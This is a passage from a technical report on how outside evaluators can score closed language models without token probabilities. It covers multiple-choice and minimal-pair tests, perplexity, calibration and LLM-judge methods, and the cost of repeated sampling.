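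Another open question is whether the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Gruver and colleagues calculated from samples of GPT-4's forecasts, is an adequate substitute for likelihood. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution. But CRPS scores each value separately, so it can miss errors in how successive values relate to each other. The two measures can also rank two imperfect forecasters differently. If they rarely do so for language models, relying on CRPS did little to weaken the GPT-4 results.

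It is also unclear whether withholding probabilities protects anything. The copying methods the Frontier Model Forum describes all use a model's ordinary outputs, and Bucknall and Trager noted in 2023 that sampled text alone could be enough for cheap imitation. Developers could reply that probabilities would make copying even cheaper or reveal a model's architecture. LawAI thinks distillation policy should focus on people who gain access illegitimately. If a short list of log-probabilities adds little to what a copier can learn from text, removing it mainly hurts evaluators.

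## Scoring fixed answers and sentences without their probabilities

Many tests of language models measure the probability a model gives to a fixed text, such as a possible answer or a sentence. Closed chat APIs do not return that probability, so outsiders usually turn the test into a question and mark the model's reply. Researchers who compared the two methods on models that allow both found that asking works poorly on small models but works better than reading probabilities on some large, recent ones. Even on those models, the two methods often make errors on different items, so a score from one doesn't reliably predict a score from the other.

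### Multiple-choice questions

Likelihood scoring marks a multiple-choice question by totalling the log-probabilities of each option's tokens, often correcting for length, and taking the highest result. Suppose the question is why the Moon shines, and the options are "It burns" and "It reflects light from the Sun". With invented probabilities, and one token per word, the results might look like this:

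| Option | Log-probabilities of its tokens | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| It burns | −0.5, −2.5 | −3.0 | −1.5 |
| It reflects light from the Sun | −0.5, −1.2, −0.9, −0.7, −0.2, −0.1 | −3.6 | −0.6 |

The wrong answer has the higher total because it is short, while the right answer has the higher average. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend on the length correction.

Wording can also distort the result. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* describes surface form competition, in which a model splits its probability among several ways of writing one answer, such as "Paris" and "PARIS", so each version looks less likely than the answer really is. Evaluators can reduce both problems by labeling the options A and B and comparing only the probabilities of the letters, though the model then has to match each letter to its option.

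Without probabilities, an evaluator can let the model write a reply and extract the answer from it. This works with any API, and the model can reason before it answers. However, the evaluator needs a rule for finding the answer in the reply. Michaelov and colleagues report that all the automatic ways of marking free text are brittle and noisy, whether they match exact strings, use a trained classifier or ask a second model. A single reply also shows only which option the model chose, whereas likelihood scoring shows how close the options were.

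The LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, supports both approaches. Only some of its task types can run on a chat API:

| Type of task | What the evaluator needs | API with top-20 log-probabilities | Text-only API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between full written answers | Log-probability of each supplied answer | No | No |
| Comparing two supplied sentences | Log-probability of each sentence | No | No |
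| Perplexity of a document | Log-probability of every token in it | No | No |
| Choosing between single letters | Log-probability of each letter | With changes, if the letters are in the list | Only by repeated sampling |
| Writing an answer | Generated text | Yes | Yes |

Rating scales are another case where one token is enough. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* asks for a rating from 1 to 5, ends the prompt just before the answer, and measures the surprisal of each digit (the negative logarithm of its probability). The digit with the lowest surprisal is the model's rating, and the entropy across the digits measures how uncertain that rating is. For example, probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.70, 0.10 and 0.05 have an entropy of 1.01, while five equal probabilities have an entropy of 1.61. In the paper's tests, which included spotting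 causal claims and figurative language, ambiguous items tended to have higher entropy. A list of the top 20 tokens may well include all five digits, but a top-5 list will omit at least one if any other token ranks in the top five.

Adapting a test to use a single token can change its result, and this may have happened in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, which used yes-or-no questions. The paper used open-weight models to find cases in which unauthorised information had a large or a small influence on the model's scores. It then measured how far removing that information moved the gap between "yes" and "no" in two closed models. GPT-4o-mini's gap moved more in the high-influence cases than in the low-influence ones (3.69 against 2.98), but GPT-4o's moved about equally in both (1.41 against 1.45). GPT-4o may behave differently, or the yes-or-no question may miss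 the effect. Finding out which would require probabilities that the API does not return.

### Minimal pairs

Linguists test a model's grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in only one feature, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compare pairs because the probability of a single sentence depends on much more than grammar. Greater length, rare words and an unusual message all lower it. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) illustrates this with sentences about moons. A model may give "The moons emerge" a low probability, even though it is grammatical, because people on Earth are more likely to talk about one moon than several. A well-matched pair keeps the length, vocabulary and message almost the same.

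Without probabilities, a researcher can show the model two sentences and ask which is better (forced choice), or show one at a time and ask whether it is acceptable. Michaelov and colleagues warn that the results of both methods also depend on how well the model answers questions about language.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much this matters. They used three sizes of Flan-T5, an open-weight model, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters (weights), and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. They gave each model four tasks:

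| Task | Material |
|---|---|
| Predict the last word of a sentence | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items |
| Choose the more plausible last word, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | 395 pairs |
| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 minimal pairs |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs |

For each task, they compared the model's probabilities with its responses to three differently worded prompts. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best result. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the prompt became less like ordinary next-word prediction. For every model that scored above chance, prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts about one sentence.

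Hu and Levy concluded that failing such a question does not show that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. But in their preliminary test of GPT-3.5 on Mandarin sentence pairs, prompting did better than comparing probabilities, picking the right sentence 80% of the time rather than 60%. They suggest that the model, which OpenAI had optimised for English, may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompts.

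Their study could not include ChatGPT or GPT-4 because OpenAI's API gave no token probabilities for chat models. Two days before a conference accepted the paper, OpenAI also stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens that researchers chose from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a non-chat model.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Later in 2023, the choice of method became central to a dispute in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models whether English sentences were grammatically correct. The models were ChatGPT and two that Hu and Levy had also studied, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The test had 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight features of English. Each model judged every sentence ten times,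 for a total of 2,400 answers.

The models were right 57.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They answered "yes" to 74.7% of the questions, and none beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences. Their answers also varied when a sentence was repeated, with a model giving its less common answer an average of 1.84 times in ten. Dentella and colleagues contrasted this with the judgements of 80 people and argued that such models are not a sound basis for theories of human language.

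Some of the variation may come from sampling. The models ran at their default settings, and if software samples from a fixed distribution in which "yes" has a probability of 0.8, about two answers in ten will be "no". Users still receive unstable answers, but the model's underlying preference need not have changed.

*Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (Hu, Mahowald and colleagues, 2024) used the same sentences but compared probabilities. Each sentence was paired with a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature, to check which version the model assigned the higher probability. Performance was at or near 100% for every feature except centre embedding, in which one clause sits inside another. People also did badly on those sentences, with 47.1% accuracy. The less surprising a sentence was to the model relative to its counterpart, the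 more often people accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 for text-davinci-002 and −0.67 for text-davinci-003.

They also questioned the answer key. Dentella and colleagues had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" and similar sentences as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted sentences of this type. Some of the other sentences marked as errors used "themselves" for one person, as many English speakers do.

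Dentella and colleagues tested how correctly and consistently a model can say whether a single sentence is grammatical. Hu and colleagues tested whether it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version of a sentence than to the ungrammatical one. This changed two things, since they used probabilities instead of answers and pairs instead of single sentences. Hu and Levy had already found that pairs help even when the model has to answer a question, so probabilities may not account for the whole difference in results.

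Hu and colleagues also questioned the models again, using the exact instructions given to the human participants, which asked for one of two letters. The two davinci models stayed near chance, so their answers on these sentences did not show the preference that was clear in their probabilities. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people by Dentella and colleagues' own answer key. A researcher with access only to text would have underestimated the older models but not the newer ones.

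A review article, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), mostly agrees with Hu and colleagues and says that the negative results "should be strongly qualified". There is still a case for asking models directly. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot can check a student's grammar needs to know what it answers, because a correct preference that appears only in its probabilities would not help the student.

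### Larger and newer models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 1,048 sentence pairs and 21 open-weight models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers read the sentence probabilities than when they asked the models. The reverse was true for larger models.

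Both methods were highly accurate, but Cohen's κ between them was only about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. κ can be low even when two methods agree on most pairs. If both were right on 90% of pairs and made unrelated errors, they would agree on 82% of pairs, but κ, calculated on right and wrong answers, would be 0. The low value therefore suggests that the methods mostly fail on different pairs.

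Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's answers match its own sentence probabilities more closely than those of other models, including near-copies that differed only in their random starting weights. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted a near-copy's. The answers reflect knowledge of grammar, but evaluators can't use them to read the model's own probability distribution.

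In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, Pasternak (2026) tested 17 newer open-weight models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families, with up to 35 billion parameters. He looked at emphasis, which can change what a sentence means. If Mary gave her teacher one book and a friend another, "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. He used 282 such pairs and marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics.

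All 17 models beat chance when Pasternak compared sentence probabilities, and for small models this was the best method. Some larger models did much better on forced choice. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one wording and 91.7% with another, both far above its accuracy with sentence probabilities. Asking about one sentence at a time was generally less accurate than forced choice.

Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely add emphasis unprompted, so every sentence in the test is an unlikely output and the difference between the two probabilities is less informative. In a forced-choice question, the emphasis is already part of the input. To test this explanation, he replaced the usual markers with random strings of symbols, which a model would be even less likely to produce. Accuracy fell for both methods, but less for forced choice, and the number of cases in which forced choice significantly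 beat sentence probabilities rose from five to twelve.

This weakens the assumption that measuring probabilities is always better than asking the model a question. Pasternak compares the two methods to producing and understanding language, and argues that a full assessment needs both. His evidence covers only one feature of English. The larger models also did slightly better than chance even without the context that made one sentence correct, so the test contained some unintended clues.

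The trend suggests that forced choice would work well on the largest closed models. Outsiders cannot check this, because they would need the sentence probabilities that developers withhold. They also cannot fairly compare a closed model's answers with an open-weight model's probabilities, because the gap between the two methods varies by model.

### First tokens and written answers

The "asking" half of these experiments often relied on probabilities too. Hu and Levy, Song and colleagues, and Pasternak compared the probabilities of possible answers, such as "A" and "B", rather than marking written replies. Comparing probabilities lets a researcher correct for a model's tendency to favour whichever option comes first.

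For example, suppose a model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 when the good sentence is option A and 0.6 when it is option B. If the model always writes its most probable answer, it answers "A" both times and is right only once. Its probabilities still show a preference for the good sentence, because "A" becomes less likely when the good sentence moves to B. With text alone, a researcher would have to repeat both questions many times to detect this preference.

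Reading the probability of the first token creates a different problem, because chat models do not always start with the answer. Suppose a model starts its reply with "The" 90% of the time, "A" 6% of the time and "B" 4% of the time, and nearly all the replies starting with "The" begin "The answer is B". Comparing the first-token probabilities of the letters gives A, but the model almost always answers B. Song and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wang and colleagues that found such mismatches in models trained to follow instructions.

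When a model's written answer disagrees with its first-token probabilities, the written answer is the better record of what users see. This mismatch is a reason to doubt one-token shortcuts, including the yes-or-no tests and rating scales that a list of the 20 most probable tokens makes possible. It does not affect minimal pairs, in which the researcher supplies every token.

Song and colleagues reduced the problem by adding "My answer is" after the question and reading the probabilities at that point. Pasternak did the same in some of his prompts. Outside evaluators cannot start a recent Claude model's reply this way, because Anthropic's API now rejects prefilled replies. They can instead ask for a single letter and check that the model gives one.

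### Perplexity of supplied text

Evaluators can turn a multiple-choice item or a minimal pair into a question for the model, but they cannot obtain a document's perplexity this way. A model can estimate how predictable a text is when asked, but that estimate is not a measurement of the probabilities it assigns to the text.

In *SIPAKosa*, Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke (2026) nevertheless report perplexities for four OpenAI chat models. They built a collection of Buddhist texts in Sinhala and Pali and tested ten models on samples of it. On the Sinhala sample, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 1.09, GPT-4o scored 1.62, and the best open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 3.29. They conclude that closed models do three to six times better than open ones.

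The OpenAI figures cannot be perplexities of the supplied sentences, because OpenAI's chat interface returns log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the method. In the main text, Gurursinghe and Jayatilleke write that closed models do not expose the necessary probabilities, so they had each model assess a sentence's quality and used its confidence in the response as a proxy. In an appendix, they write that the API returned a log-probability for every input token and that the results are exact. The API settings they list there return log-probabilities for the reply, which fits the main text.

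The numbers also fit this explanation. A perplexity of 1.09 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.92 per token, which is high for unfamiliar text but normal for a chat model's own output. The ranking would also be strange if it measured skill at predicting Sinhala, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of the four, comes first and GPT-4o comes last. The comparison therefore gives no evidence that the closed models predict these texts better than the open-weight ones.

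Two workarounds also fail. An evaluator could ask GPT-4o to repeat each sentence and use the log-probabilities of the copy, but these would be high for almost any text because the sentence is already in the prompt. The evaluator could instead send the beginning of a sentence, look for the true next token in the top-20 list, and repeat this for every token. At the collection's average of about 12 words per sentence, each sample of 1,024 sentences would take more than 12,000 requests, even if every word were a single token. If any token were missing from the list, its sentence would have no score. A chat model may also respond to the fragment instead of continuing it.

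## Measuring a model's confidence without token probabilities

Evaluators measure a model's confidence to learn whether it can flag its likely mistakes, so that people know which answers to check. The standard method uses token probabilities. Without them, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree. Both substitutes work well for some models and tasks and badly for others, and evaluators can't reliably tell from results on open-weight models which will work on a closed one.

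### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
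|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The expected calibration error is 0.12, and the model is overconfident in every bin. The figure depends partly on where the bins begin and end, because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. Some researchers use adaptive bins, which all hold the same number of answers.

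A low expected calibration error (ECE) does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores help identify its errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, with all its errors coming from confusing minutes with hours. Its ECE is zero, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

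Evaluators also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.8 has an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing, while perfect separation gives 1.

### GPT-4 before and after chat training

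OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 included two calibration plots, both based on a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. The base model's confidence nearly matched its accuracy, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After chat training, the error rose to 0.074.

To reproduce the first plot, an outsider would have needed the base model, the probability of each answer letter, and the list of questions. OpenAI's public API never offered the base model. The second plot needed the same probabilities from the chat model, and the chat interface didn't return any until around December 2023. After that, an outsider could have made a similar plot for the chat model, but could not have checked how much difference the training had made.

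Researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI had these probabilities much earlier. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), they tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and recorded the probability each model gave to the option it chose. On questions where GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. A doctor could not have seen this difference from the models' answers alone.

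### Substitutes that need only text

The simplest substitute is verbalised confidence, in which the evaluator asks the model to write a probability, either along with its answer or in a second message. This works with any API. A related method, P(True), does need token probabilities, because the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the token "True".

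Evaluators can also ask the same question several times and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. If seven of ten runs agree, the estimate is 0.7, with some sampling error because there are only ten runs. This is simple for multiple-choice letters but harder for free text, because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and answers "Canberra" four times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once and "Sydney" three times. Counting each wording separately gives an entropy of 1.28, which makes the model look very unsure. Grouping by meaning leaves two answers, with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and an entropy of 0.61. The version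 of the method that only counts answers works with a text-only API, but another version also weights each answer by its probability, which such an API doesn't provide.

Agreement measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake every time looks certain. Whether agreement matches accuracy depends on how the developer trained the model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found that base models, including some with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when answers were grouped by meaning. A version of Mistral 7B trained on example responses was still fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on people's preferences between responses was not. Reasoning before answering could also break calibration. The leading closed models have had preference training, and most reason before answering, so an evaluator can't assume that 70% agreement means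 a 70% chance of being right.

### Early evidence on stated confidence

Researchers first turned to confidence stated by the model because chat training seemed to have made token probabilities less well calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared stated confidence with the models' probabilities on three sets of factual questions, for models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

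That comparison may overstate the advantage of stated confidence for closed models, because their probabilities had to be estimated from repeated samples. Neither OpenAI's chat interface nor Anthropic's API returned log-probabilities in May 2023. Noisy estimates tend to look worse calibrated than the probabilities behind them. If an answer has a probability of 0.8, for example, some batches of ten samples will all contain that answer and give it a confidence of 1.

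However, according to Hsiao's summary, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023), by Xiong and colleagues, found that models were systematically overconfident when they put their confidence into words. These findings are compatible, since stated confidence can be better calibrated than a chat model's probabilities and still be too high. Models also tend to use only a few round numbers, so many answers get the same confidence score.

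Overconfidence persists in some newer models. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) had GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano state their confidence when labelling text for social science research. Their expected calibration errors were 0.33 and 0.27 on a dataset about humour, and 0.62 and 0.45 on one about how much emotional control a text expresses.

The paper then used texts with known labels to fit curves that convert stated confidence into a better-calibrated number. On the humour dataset, one curve cut the ECE to 0.031 for GPT-5-mini and 0.008 for GPT-5-nano. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), improved only to about 0.23. Reporting 50% for every answer would score 0.25, so the corrected confidence was still barely informative.

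### G-Eval and the verbal alternative

Developers often use one language model as a judge of another's output, for example to rate a summary from 1 to 5. Judges tend to give the same few ratings again and again, which makes it hard to rank similar outputs. G-Eval, a method from 2023, uses token probabilities to get a finer score. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the judge first writes out a list of evaluation steps. The evaluator then reads the probability of each possible rating and calculates the expected rating:

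score = Σ s × P(s) / Σ P(s), with both sums over s = 1 to 5

Suppose a judge gives one summary a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4, and gives another a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. Its most likely rating is 4 in both cases, but the expected ratings are 4.4 and 3.6.

Safety researchers also use this type of score. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o rate how well responses fit human values from 0 to 100, and weighted each number by its probability. Without log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate the weights by running the judge repeatedly. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) did this with 20 calls per score at a temperature of 1.

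Until recently, most evidence favoured log-probabilities for this kind of judging. Hsiao argued in September 2026 that the advice to use them is out of date for the newest closed models. He tested prompts that ask the judge for a true or false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100 in one call. The basic prompt explains what the numbers mean, such as 95 to 100 for absolute certainty. The full prompt also warns the judge that it has been overconfident in the past, and has it write a short case for "true", then one for "false", before giving its verdict.

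The study used 18 models across three datasets, though no dataset covered all of them:

| Dataset | What the model judges | Items | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Whether a news summary is consistent with the article, coherent and relevant | 1,700 summaries | 16 |
| AggreFact | Whether a source supports a claim | 2,700 claims | 10 |
| HelpSteer2 | The quality of a chatbot's reply | 800 replies | 9 |

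The recipe reduced calibration error on AggreFact for all ten models. The table shows six of them. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false claims.

| Model | Calibration error: basic prompt | With warning | With warning and debate | Balanced accuracy: basic prompt → full recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.1% | 81.3% → 80.2% |
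| GPT-4.1 | 11.2% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 81.7% → 79.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7% | 5.8% | 7.6% | 82.4% → 83.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7% | 7.1% | 9.1% | 81.3% → 81.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 80.9% → 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1% | 11.9% | 11.2% | 83.3% → 83.0% |

Most of the calibration gain came from the warning. The debate spread some models' scores more widely but made calibration worse for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The full recipe reduced accuracy for the older models but not the newer ones. Hsiao calls the older group "pre-2025" and the newer group "post-2025", but GPT-4.1 and several others in the older group came out during 2025.

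With the full recipe, however, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had about twice the calibration error of the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Hsiao does report that newer models judge more accurately under the recipe and that their scores follow human ratings more closely.

The comparison with G-Eval used only SummEval and four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. For each article, Hsiao checked how closely the judge's ranking of the summaries matched the ranking by human experts. He also measured how much this match depended on the experts agreeing with each other, which they did most on consistency and least on relevance. G-Eval depended less on expert agreement with the two older models, and stated confidence depended less on it with the two GPT-5 models. Stated confidence also matched the experts better with each new model, while G-Eval's results went up and down.

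### How far the reversal reaches

This supports using stated confidence as a practical way to score text with recent GPT models. It is weaker evidence that their log-probabilities have become less informative, because the two methods differed in several other ways.

G-Eval's prompt did not include the warning or the debate, and it asked for a rating from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict with a confidence. Writing out both sides of an argument may help a judge whether the evaluator then reads token probabilities or a written confidence. Results with the basic verbal prompt also improved steadily from model to model, so the debate can't explain the whole trend. A cleaner test would give both methods the same prompt, let the judge finish its debate, and then compare the probability it assigns to "true" with the confidence it writes.

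The models may also have run in different modes for G-Eval and the verbal prompts. OpenAI's interface returns log-probabilities for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 only with reasoning off, so G-Eval presumably ran that way. If the verbal prompts ran with reasoning on, some of their advantage could come from the reasoning.

On the newer models, G-Eval could also use at most 5 log-probabilities per token, down from 20, so one of the five ratings could be missing from the list. The missing rating would be less likely than everything on the list, so leaving it out would usually change the expected score very little. But when a judge is almost certain of its rating, only very small probabilities separate one summary's score from another's, and losing them could change the ranking.

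The measure of robustness is also limited. Hsiao used three of SummEval's four qualities, leaving out fluency, so each model's trend rests on three points. He shows the reversal in a chart but doesn't give the values, so its size is hard to assess. The comparison covers only GPT models, and the reversal may not hold for Claude or Gemini.

### What closed models rule out

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents*, counted how many methods of measuring a model's confidence can't be used when the model is closed. They studied models that choose where to click, given a screenshot and an instruction. A good confidence score would let the software stop before a wrong click. They ran 27 methods on four open-weight models, then tried the same methods on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

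| What the method needs | Methods | Used on the closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 5 | No |
| Hidden states (the network's internal values) | 5 | No |
| Attention (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) | 3 | No |
| Token probabilities combined with repeated answers or a follow-up question | 6 | No |
| Only the model's replies | 8 | Yes |

The 13 methods in the first three rows directly use the model's internal values or probabilities. Kumar and colleagues left out the next six because replacing the log-probabilities in their formulas would have made them different methods. Their statement that none of the 13 can run on current closed models is slightly too strong, since GPT-5.4 can return some log-probabilities with reasoning off. Full access to log-probabilities would make at most 11 of the 19 missing methods usable, because the other eight need access to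 the model's internals.

In all 16 combinations of an open-weight model and a dataset, the highest AUROC came from a method that Kumar and colleagues could not use on the closed models. The best method was based on hidden states in 13 combinations and used token probabilities in the other three.

The size of the loss varied a lot between models. On the OSWorld-G dataset, the best method for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUROC of 0.786, while checking how many of five extra clicks landed near the main one had an AUROC of 0.779. For another open model, POINTS-GUI-G-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.820 and 0.629.

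Stated confidence was more useful on the closed models than on the open ones, which fits Hsiao's view that newer closed models are better at stating their confidence. When the model gave its confidence along with its click, the average AUROC was 0.68 for the closed models and between 0.54 and 0.60 for the open ones. But results for the closed models varied widely. Gemini scored 0.966 on one dataset, where its confidence scores fell into two clusters and it was right 95% of the time in one and 2% of the time in the other. Claude scored 0.478 on OSWorld-G, slightly worse than chance.

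An evaluator also can't choose a method for a closed model by testing it on an open one. Kumar and colleagues ranked the eight shared methods on the largest open model and on each closed model. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.08, and the uncertainty range included zero. To find out which method works on a closed model, an evaluator needs that model's answers, marked right or wrong.

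### A short list of log-probabilities goes a long way

An evaluator can measure a model's confidence in a yes-or-no answer even if the API returns only the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge whether their own solutions were correct. They calculated confidence as the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

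AUROC changed by at most 0.000092 across the three models and two datasets when this score was calculated from only the 20 most likely tokens, as a commercial API might return them, instead of the full distribution. In the worst case, the top 20 tokens included neither "yes" nor "no" for 7 of 4,883 solutions.

With only the written verdict and no probabilities, AUROC fell sharply in all six cases, because a single "yes" or "no" cannot rank one "yes" above another. For Qwen2.5 on one dataset, it fell from 0.873 to 0.582. This is a weak form of text-only evaluation, since an evaluator could also ask the model to rate its confidence as a number or repeat the question.

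Repeating the question might not recover much, however, because 68% to 96% of the scores, depending on the model and dataset, were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Ten samples would usually all agree, which would leave most solutions tied.

Access to the model's internal values helped further. Gulati and Wunder trained a small classifier on them to predict which solutions were wrong. If a person could review only 5% of Gemma 3's solutions on one dataset, using the classifier to choose which ones would catch 49% of the errors, compared with 26% using the probability of "yes". The classifier did worse when they applied it to another dataset, so it needs new marked examples for each use.

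These results apply to small models that answered directly. A top-20 list would be less reliable for a model that does not start its reply with the verdict.

### Estimating calibration from yes-or-no thresholds

Evaluators can estimate a model's calibration through an API that hides every probability, if the API lets them change those probabilities. Some APIs have a setting called logit bias, which adds a chosen amount to a token's logit before the model picks a token. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026) use this setting in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* to find out whether a hidden probability is above or below a chosen threshold.

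Suppose a model must answer A or B, and the evaluator wants to know whether it gives A a probability of at least 0.8. At exactly 0.8, A's logit exceeds B's by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The evaluator subtracts 1.39 from A's logit and has the model choose its most likely token. If the model still answers A, the original probability was at least 0.8.

The evaluator asks each question only once and uses different thresholds for different questions. Suppose 1,000 questions get a threshold of 0.7 and another 1,000 get 0.8. The model answers A to 400 questions in the first group, and A is correct for 290 of them. In the second group, it answers A to 300, and A is correct for 230. Subtracting the second group's counts from the first's suggests that the model gives A a probability between 0.7 and 0.8 on about 100 of every 1,000 questions, and that A is correct for about 60 of those. The model's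 confidence on these questions is about 75%, but A is correct only about 60% of the time. Repeating this for every range gives an overall calibration error without revealing the probability for any single question.

This method's estimates are statistically noisier because each subtraction compares two different sets of questions. Plaud and colleagues prove that the average squared error has an upper limit proportional to N^(−2/5), where N is the number of questions. With full probabilities, the corresponding limit is proportional to N^(−2/3). Ten times as many questions would therefore cut the first limit by a factor of 2.5 and the second by 4.6.

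The method was tested on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, with token probabilities hidden to imitate a restricted API. Using one call per question, its estimate of calibration error was much closer to the full-access figure than an estimate based on the models' stated confidence. Repeated sampling needed several calls per question to do as well. Small models may be especially poor at stating their confidence, so the method's advantage over stated confidence could be smaller on larger models.

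Evaluators can also use the same replies to correct a model's overconfidence. The usual correction is to find the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit the right answers. With one reply per question, Plaud and colleagues recovered over 98% of the improvement that full access to probabilities would have given.

The method works only for questions with two possible answers, each a single token. It also requires an API that accepts logit bias and lets evaluators make the model always choose its most likely token, usually by setting the temperature to 0. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 do not allow a temperature of 0, so evaluators can't use the method on them without modifying it.

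## What repeated sampling can and cannot recover

If an evaluator asks the same question n times and an answer appears m times, m/n estimates the probability that the system gives it. This works well for common answers, but rare ones require many samples, and the method is infeasible for most long texts. With reasoning models, even someone who has the weights must sample to estimate how likely an answer is.

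### How many samples an estimate takes

If an answer's true probability is p, the standard error of the estimate, roughly its typical distance from p, is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.5 and 100 samples, that is 0.05. For small probabilities, the error as a share of p is more informative. To get it down to a fraction r, the evaluator needs

n = (1 − p) / (p × r²)

Estimating a probability of p = 0.01 with a 10% relative error therefore takes 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 samples. For the same relative error, the number of samples n grows about tenfold each time p is divided by ten.

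Anthropic charges $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 5. A 100-token question with a 20-token reply costs $0.001 without reasoning. The model reasons by default, and Anthropic bills the reasoning as output even when it does not return the text, so 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise the cost to $0.026.

| Probability of the answer | Samples for a 10% error | Cost with reasoning off | Cost with 1,000 reasoning tokens |
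|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | $0.10 | $2.60 |
| 0.1 | 900 | $0.90 | $23 |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | $10 | $257 |
| 0.001 | 99,900 | $100 | $2,600 |
| 0.0001 | 999,900 | $1,000 | $26,000 |

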